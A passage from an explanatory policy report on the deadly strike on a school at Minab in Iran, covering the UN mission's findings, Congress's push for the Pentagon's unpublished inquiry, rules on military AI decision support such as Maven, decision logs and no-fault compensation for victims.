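The mission also reported that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not verified it properly. American officials have described a different fault, an old database entry. The two faults could be connected. A report of a commander might explain why the compound was among the first day's targets, but it would not explain why the school had its own aim point.

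"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the finding is not binding. The mission also lacked evidence from the United States. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, accusing the Human Rights Council of bias. Neither disputed a particular fact about the school in the statements quoted in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The council created the mission to investigate Iran, and the same report accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, which makes the charge of bias harder to sustain.

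An international trial is unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for this war, but that would also expose its own officials to prosecution.

### Congress and the unpublished report

The Pentagon's inquiry began as an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation, in which an officer establishes facts and makes recommendations. A general from outside the chain of command leads it. Kumar quotes an official who told NPR that its purpose was to learn "how this mistake happened". Kumar points out that the inquiry does not itself bring prosecutions or provide reparation, and that investigators in earlier inquiries of this type checked whether troops had followed the rules of engagement and never considered war crimes.

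On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings within a week and a plan to prevent another such strike, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. They did not receive the unclassified version. In September the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, and one of its articles links the strike to his cuts to civilian protection. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, quotes the article's list of those cuts, which includes the removal of the military's most senior lawyers. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth again on 8 October.

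Congress has also tried legislation. The House version of the annual defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to send it to the Armed Services Committee, according to The Straits Times. But the 30 days cannot start until the Pentagon says it has finished. Officials told Bloomberg in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesman still called it "ongoing". A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be much harder to avoid.

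Palantir said it is not responsible for Maven's data, according to Hindustan Times, but that does not settle whether Maven could have flagged an old record. Marta Bo, a researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), said in March that platforms of this kind can flag old data and prompt further checks. In her view, failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. If Maven had such a function and nobody switched it on, whoever configured it is at fault. If it had none, some Centcom staff were relying on a feature that did not exist. The contract and the training material would probably show which of these happened, but neither is public.

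The military does not seem to have announced any discipline over Minab or payment to the families by early December. American payments to victims are usually ex gratia, meaning the government admits no wrongdoing. Even such a payment would be awkward while the president says he doesn't believe the missile was American.

### Which rules cover decision support

New rules on military AI mostly concern weapons that can choose their own targets.

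| Rule | Who has to follow it | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| **Law of war** | All parties to a conflict | Yes, because attackers must verify targets whatever software they use |
| **Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 version** | The US Defense Department | No, only weapon systems |
| **Political Declaration of 2023** | Nobody is legally bound | Yes |
| **Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons** | States that join any resulting protocol | No, only lethal autonomous weapons |

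The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are generally exempt from this review, and the directive does not govern how software helps the operator select them. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities. A revision would affect a system like Maven only if it widened the directive's scope.

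The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Its sponsors say it covers decision support as well as weapons. The states agree to train users to reduce automation bias, test systems for well-defined uses, keep their methods and data sources auditable, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. Several of these commitments address faults that officials have reported at Minab. But the declaration has no inspectors or penalties, so a state that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment.

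States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. Their expert group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Because the talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons, even an ambitious agreement would leave Maven, Lavender and similar software governed by the ordinary law of war.

That law requires more than the table may suggest. A commander has to do everything feasible to verify a target, and better tools can change what is feasible. Once software can compare every target with a public map in seconds, a commander who doesn't use it will find it harder to say that he did everything he could. But the law lacks detail about how old a record may be or how long a reviewer needs.

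### Reporting, logs and investigations

The simplest proposal is to report mistakes before they kill anyone. American civil aviation has done this since the 1970s through a confidential system run by NASA. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not extend to accidents or crimes. Similar rules for a targeting staff could protect an analyst who approved the wrong building, noticed before the strike and reported the mistake, but would not protect an officer who overrode a warning and killed civilians.

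Without such protection, people who expect punishment have reason to keep quiet about near misses. But the silence after Minab seems to have another cause as well, since investigators interviewed the staff months ago and senior officials are holding back the results. Institutions can protect junior staff who report errors without protecting the people who decide what to publish.

After an aircraft crash, the US armed forces can hold a safety investigation, in which witnesses may be promised confidentiality, and a separate legal investigation, which gathers its own evidence and can support discipline. The same arrangement could work for targeting errors. Two investigations cost more than one, and the legal investigators may never hear the most candid testimony, but the armed forces learn more about the cause than they would if every witness feared that their testimony could be used against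 them.

Decision logs would make both investigations easier. For each target, the software could record:

- the source and date of every description the reviewer saw
- any warning it displayed, and who dismissed it
- whether a person or a ranking moved the target up the list
- how long each reviewer had the file open, and who approved it.

Most of this logging takes little storage, and it would protect operators as well as expose them. An officer accused of ignoring an old record could show that her screen never displayed its date. Logs have limits, though. The tapes in the Vincennes inquiry recorded the ship's data but not what the captain was looking at. Bo suggests audit trails based on blockchain, which makes later changes to a record easy to detect. A copy held by an office outside the command would protect the record about as well, and would also survive if somebody deleted the original.

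These logs could reveal sources and show an enemy how to hide, which is a legitimate reason not to publish them but not a good reason to avoid keeping them. Investigators with security clearances can read classified material and publish a summary of what went wrong, as the senators requested. They would need to be independent of the command that carried out the strike and have their own authority to publish. The general investigating Minab is reportedly independent of that command but lacks the authority to publish, while the UN mission could publish but had no access to American files. OpenAI's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face had a similar problem, because the company could redact the outside investigators' report.

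### Paying without proof of fault

If governments compensated the family of every civilian they killed by mistake, families would not have to prove recklessness or wait for a secret report. Crootof has argued for such schemes for years. They especially suit failures that many people contributed to, because nobody has to decide who was most at fault. A government might also admit mistakes more readily if doing so did not imply that somebody had committed a crime.

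Compensation would have to be much larger than it has been to change anyone's behaviour. After Kunduz, the US military paid about $6,000 for each person killed. The 1996 settlement for Iran Air 655 averaged about $250,000 per victim. At that rate, compensation for the 157 people Airwars identified would total about $39 million, or roughly $80 million after inflation, which would buy the Navy about 40 Tomahawks. The payments would matter to each family, but the total is trivial next to the cost of a war, so compensation alone would probably not persuade a commander to wait a day for better intelligence.

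Payment without fault could also let a government buy its way out of an investigation, so families should be able to accept the money without giving up the right to learn what happened. Getting the money to them would be difficult, because American officials would have to identify the victims in an enemy country, perhaps through a government they don't trust, and somebody would have to decide who was a civilian. That decision would be unusually easy at Minab, since most of the dead were children at school.
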